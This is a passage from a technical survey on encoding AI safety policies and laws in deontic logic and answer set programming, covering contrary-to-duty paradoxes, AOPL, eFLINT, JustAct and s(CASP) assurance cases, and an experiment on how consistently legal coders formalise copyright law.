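6. $O(\neg r)$, from lines 1 and 5
7. $O(r)$, from lines 3 and 4
8. $\neg O(\neg r)$, from line 7 by the third rule, which contradicts line 6

If a policy requires staff both to report and not to report, dropping the third rule would not help much. The two duties still combine into a duty to do the impossible, $O(r \wedge \neg r)$. Since an impossible statement implies every statement, every action becomes obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion. An auditor who followed the logic could conclude, for example, that staff must publish the model's weights.

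The translation puts the operator in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but only in front of the consequence in line 3, so an obvious repair is to put it in the same place in both. Hatschka shows why both versions of this repair fail. If line 3 becomes $O(d \to r)$, it follows from line 1 alone, because "if staff deploy, they report" is automatically true in a world without a deployment. For the same reason, the policy now also contains the duty "if staff deploy, they delete the logs". If line 2 becomes $\neg d \to O(\neg r)$, it follows from line 4, since a conditional with a false condition counts as true. Either repair makes one sentence of the policy redundant, although deleting that sentence from the English text would change the policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same choice between an inconsistent translation and one whose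 sentences are not independent, and groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the operators, the conditional, or the treatment of agents or time.

Giving the duties times may resolve some versions of the paradox, including this one, where the duty not to report could hold until the deployment and the duty to report from then on. Other versions have no before and after. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats one in which there must be no dogs, there must be no warning sign if there are no dogs, and there must be a sign if there are dogs. A policy that bans keeping model weights on laptops, but requires a label on any laptop that has them, would work the same way.

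### Which duty remains after a breach

Philosophers disagree about when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. Those who accept factual detachment infer a duty once its condition is true, so staff who deployed m must report. Those who accept deontic detachment infer a duty once its condition is obligatory. Staff ought not to deploy m, and they ought not to report if they don't deploy it, so on this view they ought not to report. If the company deploys m and stays silent, an auditor who accepts factual detachment finds two breaches, the deployment and the silence, while one who accepts deontic detachment finds only the deployment.

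According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, the second camp writes a conditional duty as a single unit, $O(q \mid p)$, which in an early version is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The best worlds overall contain neither a deployment nor a report, while the best worlds with a deployment contain a report, so both duties can hold without contradiction. However, $O(r \mid d)$ and a deployment do not together imply that a report is now due, which leaves it unclear what the conditional is for. Members of this camp often allow the inference when the condition is settled in some sense, for instance because nobody can change it any more. A past deployment would count as settled, but a scheduled one that staff could still cancel would not.

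### Weak constraints, where a breach costs a penalty

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) encodes duties as weak constraints, which a solver satisfies where possible. An ordinary constraint removes any answer set that violates it, while a weak constraint, written ":~", only adds a penalty. Each penalty has a weight and a level. The solver selects the answer sets with the lowest total penalty at the highest level and uses lower levels only to break ties.

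All their programs share a core. For every action, an answer set must settle whether the action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The core excludes answer sets in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, obligatory but not done, or forbidden but done. It also charges one point at level 1 for every obligation or prohibition, so that the solver doesn't add duties without need. With the names spelled out, their method gives this encoding of the policy on m:

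```
:~ -forbidden(deploy). [1:2]
:~ -do(deploy), -forbidden(report). [1:2]
:~ do(deploy), -obligatory(report). [1:2]
```

The first line adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 if deploying m is not forbidden. The second and third lines each add a penalty of 1 if the matching duty about the report is missing. Without facts about what staff did, the optimal answer set forbids both actions, contains neither of them, and has a total penalty of 0 at level 2.

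Adding the fact do(deploy) removes the contradictory duties and leaves staff with a duty to report. The core doesn't allow forbidden(deploy) and do(deploy) together, so every answer set must contain -forbidden(deploy) and incur one penalty point. The second line no longer applies, and the solver avoids a further point by making the report obligatory.

The answer set also no longer contains the broken prohibition, and only the penalty shows the breach. Anyone who defines permission as the absence of prohibition, as standard deontic logic does, would read -forbidden(deploy) to mean that staff were allowed to deploy m. And because an obligatory action must also be done, the answer set contains a filed report even if the record doesn't mention one. This is sensible for an agent choosing its next move, which is the method's purpose, but an auditor has to enter every known act and omission and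 then check which weak constraints the answer set violates.

Hatschka and colleagues worked through one paradox from each of three groups. Ross's paradox is that, in standard deontic logic, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail or burn it, which burning the letter would satisfy. Their program has two answer sets, and neither contains a duty to burn the letter. In Plato's dilemma, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a child to hospital. Placing the emergency at a higher level leaves a single answer set, which contains the duty to help the child.

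The third example matters most for safety policies. A cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so a seaside fence breaks no rule and can be any colour. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so a white fence inland is still a breach, though a lesser one. The encoding removes the penalty when an exception applies and imposes it when there is a breach. The same distinction applies to "staff may deploy m if they file a report" and "staff must not deploy m, and must file a report if they do". A company that deploys m and files the report complies with the first rule but breaks the second.

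Weights and levels also let the encoder trade duties against each other. For example, three lesser duties with weight k can together balance one with weight 3k. Policy texts seldom include such ratios, so the encoder may have to decide how many missing reports are as bad as one forbidden deployment. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all duties comparable, which may not suit every set of norms.

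### The Pac-Man test

To test compliance, Hatschka and colleagues used their rules to filter the moves of a Pac-Man player trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to score points. The player can normally eat two ghosts for points after swallowing a large pellet. A "vegan" rule forbids eating either ghost, and a "vegetarian" rule forbids eating only the blue one. They compared their filter with an earlier one by Neufeld and others, which used a logic of defeasible duties. The player trained for 250 games, and the filter then ran for 1,000 games.

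| Rules | Filter | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Orange ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Earlier logic | 90.7% | 23 | 20 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 13 | 18 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Earlier logic | 94.0% | 10 | 790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 1 | 788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | Weak constraints | 89.9% | 2 | 43 | 6.7 s |

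Some breaches are unavoidable, for instance when two frightened ghosts corner the player. Under the vegetarian rule, the player won fewer games with the new filter, probably because the player would lose rather than eat the blue ghost.

The test covers prohibitions more than broken duties. Only the "weak vegan" rules specify what the player must do after eating a ghost, which is to stop for one move, after which the player may eat orange ghosts. Hatschka and colleagues note that the duty to stop isn't always a contrary-to-duty obligation, since eating a ghost is not always a breach. They also had to translate "do not eat the ghost" by hand into bans on particular moves near a frightened ghost. They expect this work to become cumbersome for a duty such as making sure a child stays dry, because the agent must also prevent other things from getting the child wet. Schmitt (2025) has since combined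 deontic logic, answer set programming and reinforcement learning in an extended version of FrozenLake, another game environment.

### Hard constraints, where a breach switches the duty off

Gupta and colleagues translate norms directly into ordinary constraints. "p is obligatory" becomes ":- not p", which removes every answer set without p, and "p is forbidden" becomes ":- not -p", which removes every answer set in which p is not shown to be false. A duty to do p if q becomes ":- q, not p". They use the same constraint whether the operator applies to the whole conditional or only to its consequent, which removes the difference between lines 2 and 3 that produced Chisholm's contradiction.

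A constraint that nobody can violate would leave no room for broken duties. Gupta and colleagues therefore write the primary duty as a rule that becomes inactive after a breach. Their program for the dogs and the warning sign fits the policy on m exactly:

```
deploy :- not -deploy, not deploy.
:- -deploy, not -report.
:- deploy, not report.
deploy.
```

The first line has the self-defeating form "p :- not p" with an extra condition. It removes any answer set in which a deployment is neither established nor shown not to have happened. Once the last line establishes the deployment, the first line has no effect. If the solver may assume a report or its absence, the only answer set is {deploy, report}. For records that settle whether staff deployed and reported, the two encodings give these results:

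| What staff did | Weak constraints: points at level 2 | Hard constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment, no report | 0 | {-deploy, -report} |
| No deployment, but a report | 1 | no answer set |
| Deployment and a report | 1 | {deploy, report} |
| Deployment, no report | 2 | no answer set |

With hard constraints, if staff deploy m and then report it, the program has an answer set that doesn't record the breach. If they deploy m and don't report it, the program has no answer set. In the release policy, a missing answer set was a sign of defective rules. Here it can also mean that the rules are sound and someone broke one, so an auditor has to find out which is true before reporting a defect or a breach.

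Gupta and colleagues offer a remedy for the missing trace. The encoder can give the switch its own name:

```
ignore_ban :- not -deploy, not ignore_ban.
ignore_ban :- deploy.
```

These two rules replace the first line of the program, and the atom ignore_ban now appears in the answer set whenever staff deploy m. In their longest example, a man must return a borrowed car by noon and with enough charge. If he falls ill and returns it late, the program derives a named failure to return it by noon. If he is late for no listed reason, the program has no answer set. Whoever writes the program therefore has to list the breaches it can process and their causes.

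However, a named switch doesn't distinguish breaches from exceptions. Gupta and colleagues encode the rule "don't eat with your fingers, unless you are served asparagus" the same way as Chisholm's broken duty, so being served asparagus switches off the duty just as breaking it would. Whether `ignore_ban` marks a breach or an exception depends on what the person who encoded the rule meant by it.

They report that their method resolves a longer list of paradoxes, including Chisholm's, Ross's and Forrester's. In Forrester's paradox, nobody may kill, but anyone who kills ought to kill gently. Killing gently is killing, so standard deontic logic derives a duty to kill, while their program only excludes killing that is not gentle. For Sartre's dilemma between joining the Resistance and staying with one's mother, the program returns one answer set for each choice. In Ross's paradox, a duty that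 a letter be mailed implies a duty that it be mailed or burned. They come closer to dismissing this paradox than resolving it, arguing that nobody has a basis for adding "or burned".

### Allowed, or merely not forbidden

"Staff may deploy internal research models" can mean that the company has granted a permission or only that no rule forbids such deployments. The verdict on m already depended on this difference, which also matters when the policy is silent. Suppose staff deploy a model that isn't a research model and that no rule mentions. The two readings lead to different tests for a breach:

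```
breach(m) :- deployed(m), forbidden(m).
breach(m) :- deployed(m), not permitted(m).
```

There is no breach under the first rule, but there is under the second. A reader can defend the first reading from the text by pointing out that the policy contains no prohibition, or the second by asking why the company would permit research deployments if staff could already deploy anything. The first reading suits a text that restricts people who are otherwise free to act, and the second suits a list of authorisations, such as who may copy model weights. A single company policy may well contain both kinds of text, so the drafter has to settle the question sentence by sentence.

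Standard deontic logic treats an action as permitted whenever it isn't forbidden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the logic's definitions make every action obligatory, forbidden or optional, so the rules can have no gaps, and it can't represent what an authority has explicitly permitted. One way to allow gaps is to add an operator for "according to this set of rules", so that the rules can leave an action's status unspecified.

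Gupta and colleagues translate "p is permitted" as ":- -p", which removes every answer set that contains -p. If a release policy permits staff to deploy m and the record establishes that they did not, the program has no answer set, even though not using a permission doesn't violate it.

The word "should" causes a related problem. A policy might tell staff that they should have an outside evaluation but may skip it. If $O$ stands for "should", this ordinary advice becomes a contradiction in standard deontic logic, where $O$ rules out permission to do otherwise. Reserving $O$ for "must" avoids the contradiction but leaves no operator for "should".

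### What the EU AI Act requires of a logic

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) identifies the kinds of statement that a formal version of the Act would need. The basic ones have regular wording, with "shall" for most obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions. The paper also finds contrary-to-duty obligations, beliefs, references to time, exceptions, vague terms, and duties tied to particular agents, often several in one sentence.

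Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw, disable or recall it. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation because the system should have conformed from the start. The provider's belief or reason for belief triggers the duty, so two auditors could agree that a system did not conform but disagree about whether the duty had arisen.

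To match Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak adds that a provider whose system complies "must not" take corrective action, but concedes in a footnote that "need not" might be more appropriate. Under "must not", a provider that recalls a compliant system as a precaution is in breach, whereas "need not" would allow the recall. "Need not" would also remove the contradiction in this example, so the case for a stronger logic rests partly on a doubtful reading of the text. The same question applies to the policy on m, since a real company might not require a report without a deployment but would hardly forbid one.

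Another example concerns a "notified body", an organisation that an authority has designated to assess AI systems. If the body "no longer" meets the Act's requirements, the authority must investigate. Lawniczak points out that the Act can be read as requiring the body to meet them only before its designation. On that reading, a later failure violates nothing, and the duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional duty. If the requirements continue to apply after designation, the body is in breach, and the same duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

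Lawniczak recommends the dyadic deontic logic of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations. It distinguishes ideal from actual obligations and has an operator for conditional ones. Other logics are needed for duties that belong to particular agents (logics of agency), beliefs (epistemic logic), time (temporal logic), exceptions (nonmonotonic logic) and vague terms (fuzzy logic).

The experiments cover only part of this list, leaving beliefs, time, exceptions and vagueness untested. Lawniczak wrote selected duties in Carmo and Jones's logic inside Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. In a simplified version of Article 20, the software proved that the provider of a non-compliant system must inform the authorities. It also found a counterexample to the claim that the provider must kill everyone, which showed that the breach did not make everything obligatory. However, the encoding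 left out the provider's belief and triggered the duty on actual non-compliance. Adding agents was harder, because the model finder could not confirm that the axioms of one logic of agency were consistent, and a flexible extension of Carmo and Jones's logic handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly.

### Choosing a logic is already an interpretation

Carmo and Jones have revised their system several times since 1997, but the latest version can still yield a conclusion that few readers would accept. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives one from an example about exam grades. The example assumes that a student who will get an A or a B ought to get the A, and that one who will get a C or a D ought to get the C.

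1. What is obligatory among a set of options depends only on those options. So "A or C" is obligatory in both cases, since the first excludes C and the second excludes A.
2. Whatever is obligatory in two cases is obligatory when they are combined, so "A or C" is obligatory among A, B, C and D.
3. An obligation survives when the options narrow, as long as someone can still meet it. If A becomes impossible, "A or C" is obligatory among B, C and D.
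4. Only C can now satisfy it, so the student ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

Article 20 lists four corrective actions without ranking them. If a regulator ranked them and the best were impossible, the same reasoning could make the third-best obligatory, and an auditor would then have to fault a provider for choosing the second-best.

Such results support the objection that choosing a deontic logic already involves interpreting the policy. Kjos-Hanssen quotes the legal theorist Jaap Hage, who argues that deontic logic is used to reason both about what would be ideal and about what people ought to do in the actual world, and that these roles are "hard to reconcile in one logic". A company that has deployed m wants to know what to do now, while an auditor also wants to know what should have happened. Using a logic that covers only one of these questions favours one reading of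 the text, even if the encoder translated each sentence faithfully.

Hage acknowledges that a logic might combine the two kinds of reasoning in separate parts, and credits Carmo and Jones with doing so. Lawniczak avoids committing to one logic by using LogiKEy, a framework that expresses many logics within a single higher-order logic, so that researchers can encode the same article in several logics and test them with the same tools. Gupta and colleagues argue that a good formalism should handle these puzzles simply because people handle them easily, and that treating norms as constraints avoids most of the complexity. Hatschka and colleagues use the paradoxes as tests, and found that leaving some out would have made them miss important features of norms, such as the difference between exceptions and breaches.

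Testing is the most useful of these replies for a policy drafter, who can settle part of the choice without naming a logic. The policy on m could add the sentence "Staff who deploy a model over the threshold are in breach and must file a report, and filing it does not cure the breach." This rules out any encoding whose answer set does not record the breach. It also rules out the readings that filing the report earns an exemption and that staff who have deployed m still ought not to report it.

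## Policy languages and assurance tools defined by logic programs

Few people who draft safety policies will want to write logic programs, which require choosing a form of negation in almost every line. A policy language lets them write statements in a small vocabulary, with words such as "permitted" and "normally", and a fixed translation turns the statements into rules for a solver. The language's designers decide once how to handle priorities and missing information, and their decisions apply to every policy written in the language.

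### Strict and defeasible rules in AOPL

Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, introduced AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, for agents that act in a changing environment. A strict rule has no exceptions. It makes an action permitted or not permitted under given conditions, or it imposes or lifts a duty to perform or omit the action. A defeasible rule adds a label and the word "normally", and a "prefer" statement ranks two defeasible rules. The release policy, with priority for the capability threshold, takes three lines:

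```
d1(M): normally permitted(deploy(M)) if research(M)
d2(M): normally -permitted(deploy(M)) if crosses(M)
prefer(d2(M), d1(M))
```

The translation, as Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, sets it out, produces these rules:

```
permitted(deploy(M)) :- research(M), not ab(d1(M)), not -permitted(deploy(M)).
-permitted(deploy(M)) :- crosses(M), not ab(d2(M)), not permitted(deploy(M)).
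ab(d1(M)) :- crosses(M).
```

"ab" is short for "abnormal". A defeasible rule applies unless it is abnormal or the program derives the opposite conclusion. The preference makes d1 abnormal whenever the condition of d2 holds, so only the prohibition applies to a research model over the threshold.

Gelfond and Lobo define two properties that a drafter can check before any case arises. Both refer to states, where a state settles every changeable fact, such as whether m crosses the threshold. A policy is consistent if its program has at least one answer set in every possible state, and categorical if it has exactly one in every possible state. Three versions of the release policy compare as follows:

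| Version | Answer sets when m is a research model over the threshold | Consistent | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible, with the preference | 1 | yes | yes |
| Defeasible, without the preference | 2 | yes | no |
| Strict | 0 | no | no |

A categorical policy can still leave open whether an action is permitted. If m is neither a research model nor over the threshold, the version with the preference has one answer set, which neither permits nor forbids deploying m. In AOPL, an action is strongly compliant if the program entails a permission for it, weakly compliant if the program doesn't entail a prohibition, and non-compliant if the program entails a prohibition. Deploying m is therefore weakly but not strongly compliant. These two standards match the two tests for a breach in the discussion of permissions. A policy written in AOPL still has to state which standard staff must meet.

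### Actions that are both required and unauthorised

Inclezan's paper is about finding defects in such policies. Its main example extends one of Gelfond and Lobo's:

1. A military officer may not command a mission they authorised.
2. A colonel may command a mission they authorised.
3. A military observer can never authorise a mission.
4. A military officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

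The first two sentences conflict for a colonel who authorised a mission. Gelfond and Lobo wrote that they "naturally assume them to be defeasible", and ranked the colonel's permission higher. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to an engineer, who may know less about the subject than the policy's author. Resolving conflicts this way would also be hard to automate or repeat across a large policy. Her framework instead shows the policy's author the two conflicting sentences and the facts that make them conflict.

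To do this, she attaches the original English sentence to each rule and stores the rules as data, which a general program then applies. The conclusions "permitted" and "not permitted" become terms inside a predicate called "holds", so one answer set can contain both. Under the original translation, the conflict would leave no answer set and nothing to inspect. The framework looks for three defects in permissions:

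- Inconsistency, where rules derive both a permission and a prohibition.
- Underspecification, where no rule about the action exists or none applies.
- Ambiguity, where some answer sets permit the action and others forbid it.

It also looks for conflicts between duties and permissions, which AOPL does not treat as inconsistencies because no rule connects the two. Suppose an officer below the rank of colonel authorised a mission, and a superior then orders him to command it. Sentence 4 requires him to take command and sentence 1 forbids it, yet the program has an answer set containing both conclusions. Inclezan gives this conflict the highest of three urgency levels because the officer breaks one of the sentences whether he takes command or refuses. The middle level covers an action that is permitted although the agent has a duty not to do it, since the agent can comply by not acting. The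 lowest level covers a duty to do something that the policy neither permits nor forbids.

The middle level matters for the release policy. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) notes that AOPL, unlike deontic logic, does not equate the absence of permission with a duty to refrain. One encoder could therefore write "staff may not deploy models over the threshold" as a denial of permission, and another as a duty not to deploy. If both make their rules strict, the first policy is inconsistent, while the second is consistent and categorical, with a single answer set that permits staff to deploy m and obliges them not to. Gelfond and Lobo's two checks would find a fault only in the first encoding, although both encode the same English sentence.

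No such check can establish that a rule matches its sentence. Sentence 2 covers missions that the colonel authorised, but the encoding that Inclezan reproduces permits a colonel to command any mission. If someone else authorised the mission, the English neither permits nor forbids the colonel to command it, but the encoding permits it. The rules can still be consistent and categorical. A person comparing the rule with its attached sentence could notice the difference, but the solver uses the sentence only as a label.

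Inclezan supports the framework with definitions and short proofs, and leaves building a system that policy writers could easily use for future work. She assumes that no rule depends on another permission or duty, and that every relevant fact is known. The second assumption excludes cases like the Codex dispute, where nobody had established whether the model had long-range autonomy, unless the drafter adds a separate term for whether anyone tested for that autonomy.

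Later designs differ in how an agent should handle these policies. *APIA* (2021), an architecture for agents that plan their own actions, treats a conflict between a duty and a prohibition as an inconsistency. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), an agent that violates a policy incurs a penalty, much like the one that weak constraints impose for broken duties.

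### How renaming a term changed a verdict in eFLINT

eFLINT is a language for writing laws, contracts and organisational policies as executable rules, and people have used it since 2020 for data-sharing agreements and parts of the EU's data protection regulation. A specification defines facts, actions and duties, and a scenario lists what happened. The interpreter, a program that applies the specification to the scenario, reports prohibited actions and unmet duties.

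*A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) shows that this was not enough to determine what a specification meant. In its example, anyone who accesses a dataset must notify whoever controls it within ten time steps, and the administrator controls a dataset if no other user does. Amy controls a set of X-rays, and Bob accesses it at time 9. By the plain reading, Amy alone controls the X-rays, but the original interpreter left the administrator in control as well and required Bob to notify them both by time 19. When only the name of the type "user" was changed, to "agent", the administrator no longer had control. If Bob notified only Amy, he would therefore be in breach under the first version and compliant under the second.

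The fault was in how the interpreter handled absent facts. It evaluated clauses one at a time and added their conclusions as it went, without recording which absences it had relied on. It could therefore draw a conclusion because a fact was absent, add that fact later, and still keep the conclusion. The result depended on the order of evaluation, which depended on the names of the types.

The published description of eFLINT left negation, "for all", and aggregation (such as counts and maxima) undefined. All three depend on which facts are missing as well as which are present. For example, a rule that lets staff release a model if fewer than two reviewers object gives a different result if the interpreter counts objections before it has derived them all.

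Esterhuyse and colleagues gave the language a second definition by translating it into rules for Clingo, under the stable model semantics. The translation numbers the states of a scenario, and a fact that an event creates persists until another event terminates it. The rules derive conclusions that depend on an absence separately in each state, so the administrator controls the X-rays exactly when nobody else does. The definition also settles details that prose tends to omit. For instance, if one step both creates and terminates a fact, the creation takes precedence.

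Clingo then served as the new interpreter, and they compared its output with that of the old one. The two disagreed on small specifications such as these:

| Specification | Old interpreter | New interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| x holds if there is no y; y holds | both x and y | y only |
| p holds if p does not hold | p | no stable model |
| f(0) holds if f(1) does not; f(1) holds if f(0) does not | f(1) only | two stable models, one for each |

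The old interpreter gave the correct result for the first specification when x was renamed to z. The last specification has the same form as the release policy without a priority, and the old interpreter would have given an auditor one of its two outcomes without indicating that there was another.

The full comparison covered 108 pairs of specifications and scenarios, from 43 specifications. One was a formal version of a Dutch data-sharing agreement, which the researchers believe is the most complex and realistic eFLINT specification. The interpreters disagreed only where a conclusion depended on the absence of a fact. This is good evidence that the translation preserved the rest of the language. But the researchers chose the tests and decided which disagreements to expect, and they did not compare the results with how lawyers would apply the agreement.

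Clingo can also search for scenarios instead of checking a given one. Esterhuyse and colleagues had it look for a case where everyone takes only permitted actions and somebody still violates a duty. It found none in up to 1,000 states, but this meant little because no action in the specification advanced the clock, so no deadline could pass. Once they tied the clock to the sequence of states, Clingo found violations, including one in which Dan accesses the X-rays and fails to inform Amy by time 11. An auditor who gets a "no violations possible" result should first check that the encoding allows violations at all.

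The new interpreter doesn't yet replace the old one entirely. According to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), it needs the whole specification and scenario before it starts, and it still lacks some reasoning features.

### Actions that carry their own justification

An auditor can run these tools only with access to the relevant rules, and organisations may not want to disclose all their rules. In medical research, even a rule requiring proof of a patient's consent can reveal that the patient has cancer. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) addresses this with a framework in which whoever acts must supply enough policy information to show that the action is permitted.

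Agents, which may be organisations, people or programs, publish statements containing rules. They also maintain a shared list of agreements. An action comes with a payload, a bundle of statements that the actor has chosen as its justification, and it is permitted if it meets three conditions:

- It is based, meaning that the payload includes an agreement in force at the time.
- It is sourced, meaning that the author of every message in the payload really stated it.
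- It is valid, meaning that the combined rules do not derive the special fact "error".

Suppose the agreement contains Amy's rule "error if bob reads data1". If Bob bases an action on the agreement and adds "bob reads data1", the payload derives an error and the action is prohibited. Bob cannot hide who wrote a rule, because the framework adds a copy of each rule with its author's name attached. For example, Bob's statement also appears as "bob says (bob reads data1)", which other rules can refer to.

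Any auditor can recompute the action's validity and effects from the payload alone, without seeing anyone's other policies, and will get the same result. To check that the action was based, the auditor also needs to know which agreements were in force when Bob acted, since the agents can replace them. The researchers prove that a permitted action stays permitted, whatever statements people add later, as long as its agreement remains in force. If the agreement lapses, Bob's past action still counts as proper behaviour, because the test applies to the time he acted.

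The payload needs only one agreement, and Bob chooses which. He can pick the most lenient agreement available and leave out any ordinary statement that would count against him. Drafters therefore have to include a prohibition meant to bind everyone in every agreement an actor could rely on.

### Why Slick does not use answer sets

JustAct works with various policy languages, and the researchers demonstrate it with one called Slick. They had given eFLINT a stable model semantics, but chose the well-founded semantics for Slick because several authors write the rules without knowing what the others will contribute. In their example, Amy's rule makes her a leader if Bob is one, Bob's rule makes him a leader if Amy is not, and Dan's rule makes him a leader unconditionally. These rules have no stable model, so the contradiction between Amy's and Bob's rules would also leave open whether Dan leads.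 Under the well-founded semantics, Dan is a leader, and only Amy's and Bob's statuses are unknown.

For permissions, however, JustAct treats an unknown fact like a false one, and this creates a loophole. Suppose Amy's agreement allows Bob to read some scans only with consent, and stops him from declaring the consent himself:

```
error if bob reads scans and not consent.
error if bob says consent.
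```

If Bob's payload contains nothing about consent, Amy's first rule derives an error. If he adds the fact "consent", the framework adds "bob says consent", and her other rule derives one. But suppose he adds a rule that defeats itself:

```
bob reads scans.
consent if not consent.
```

Now "consent", "bob says consent" and "error" are all unknown. By the paper's definition, a payload is valid unless "error" is true, so this one is valid and Bob may read the scans. Under answer set semantics, the same rules would have no answer set, and an auditor would report a defect. Slick's interpreter lists unknown facts separately, so a developer could close the loophole by rejecting any payload in which "error" is unknown. The paper is already similarly cautious about rules that might run forever, and makes a policy invalid if evaluating it exceeds a fixed number of steps.

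The evidence for the JustAct framework is stronger than the evidence for its policy language, Slick. The researchers checked their theorems in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but left out the function that computes which facts are true in a Slick policy. They implemented that function and a system for exchanging data in the programming language Rust. As a case study, they reproduced usage scenarios from Brane, an existing system for processing medical data. The implementation lets agents misbehave and logs what they do, and an inspection tool displays each action's payload, its effects and whether it was permitted. An auditor can use the tool to establish that Bob presented a valid justification, but she has to investigate separately whether the patient actually consented.

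### Testing a safety argument with s(CASP)

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power often have to judge arguments that a system is safe, as well as check whether anyone broke a rule. An assurance case sets out such an argument as a tree, with a main claim at the top, more specific claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. It can also contain defeaters, which are recorded doubts about a claim or evidence. Most assurance case software checks only the tree's structure, so people have to judge whether the statements support one another.

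In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) translate the statements in an assurance case into a logic program. The person writing the case first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" has the object "ArduCopter software", the property "fit for purpose" and the environment "intended environment". Language models can suggest this breakdown, though the researchers describe the support as limited. An extension to their editing tool then turns claims and arguments into rules, and evidence into facts.

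The solver is s(CASP), which works backwards from a question and uses only the rules that bear on it, so it does not have to compute whole answer sets. If it can prove the main claim, it returns a justification tree that shows which rules and facts support each step. If it can't, the user asks for the negation of the claim and gets a tree that explains the failure. A simplified safety argument for a model m shows how this works:

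```
safe(m) :- tested(m), monitored(m), -bypass(m).
tested(m).
monitored(m).
```

The defeater is the doubt that someone could bypass the safeguards. The query "safe(m)" fails because nothing establishes "-bypass(m)", and the query "not safe(m)" succeeds with that missing support as its explanation. The strong negation follows Murugesan and colleagues' translation, where an open doubt blocks a claim until someone refutes the doubt. If the rule used "not bypass(m)" instead, the claim would stand until someone proved the doubt correct.

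They test an argument for several other properties:

- Consistency rules exclude combinations such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" for the same object.
- Adequacy rules list everything that a claim needs. For the drone software ArduCopter, the claim at the top requires that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous, and s(CASP) can report which of these is missing.
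- Completeness rules require a property of every object of a given type. In one example, s(CASP) identified a security assessment that nobody had recorded as finished.

Such checks find only the problems for which someone has written a rule. The paper's introductory example is an argument that Tim, a student, is safe to drive a teenager to a football game. It includes evidence about Tim's driving but nothing about the condition of his car, and s(CASP) would flag this only if an adequacy rule required evidence about the car. If one author records a property as "secure" and another as "no_known_vulnerabilities", a consistency rule written for one name won't catch a conflict involving the other. Two reviewers who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether the adequacy rules are strict enough.

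Murugesan and colleagues illustrate the method on ArduCopter and report further case studies from avionics and nuclear power, with positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases. They don't report how many people took part, what tasks they did or how they performed without the tool. Even so, the papers on AOPL, eFLINT and JustAct describe less contact with evaluators. None of these papers reports a trial in which working auditors used the tools on the same case, so it is unknown whether using them would make auditors agree with each other more often.

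## Experiments in which several people or models formalise the same text

A solver can make auditors agree only after someone has translated the policy into rules. The most direct evidence of how much translators agree comes from experiments in which several people or language models encoded the same passages of law.

### Three coders and the Australian Copyright Act

*Encoding Legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2020 in which three legally trained research assistants separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The assistants had already worked together on a project to turn legislation into code.

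The coders used defeasible deontic logic, which combines rules that allow exceptions with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. A "superiority relation" ranks conflicting rules, much as "prefer" does in AOPL. If two applicable rules conflict and neither ranks higher, neither rule's conclusion follows. In this logic, the release policy without a priority would neither permit nor forbid staff to deploy m.

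In the first week, each coder had up to seven and a half hours to encode four exceptions to copyright infringement, including those for research and for news reporting. They could not talk to each other. At the start of the second week they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. For each pair of coders, Witt and colleagues divided the number of shared items by the average number of items the two had written:

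$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\tfrac{1}{2}(|A| + |B|)}$$

A program counted an item as shared only if the wording matched. The researchers then standardised capital letters and tenses, removed words such as "the", repaired some rules that would not run, and counted again.

| Average similarity | Week 1, as written | Week 1, cleaned | Week 2, as written | Week 2, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
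| Terms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 57.64% | 84.86% |
| Rules | 0% | 16.85% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

In the first week, the three coders wrote 68, 59 and 70 rules, and no two coders wrote an identical rule. After the meeting, they shared more than half their terms, but before the cleaning only one pair of coders shared any rules, and that pair shared roughly one.

These percentages measure wording, so coders with 0% agreement could still have reached the same verdicts. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two. A rule also matches only if all its terms do. If each rule had five terms and each term had an independent 85% chance of matching, all five would match in about 44% of rules, not far above the 38.72% in the table. Much of the disagreement over rules may therefore come from different choices of names. The researchers did not run the three encodings on a common set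 of cases, which would have shown whether their verdicts differed. They also caution that the two weeks are not directly comparable, because the coders worked on different sections.

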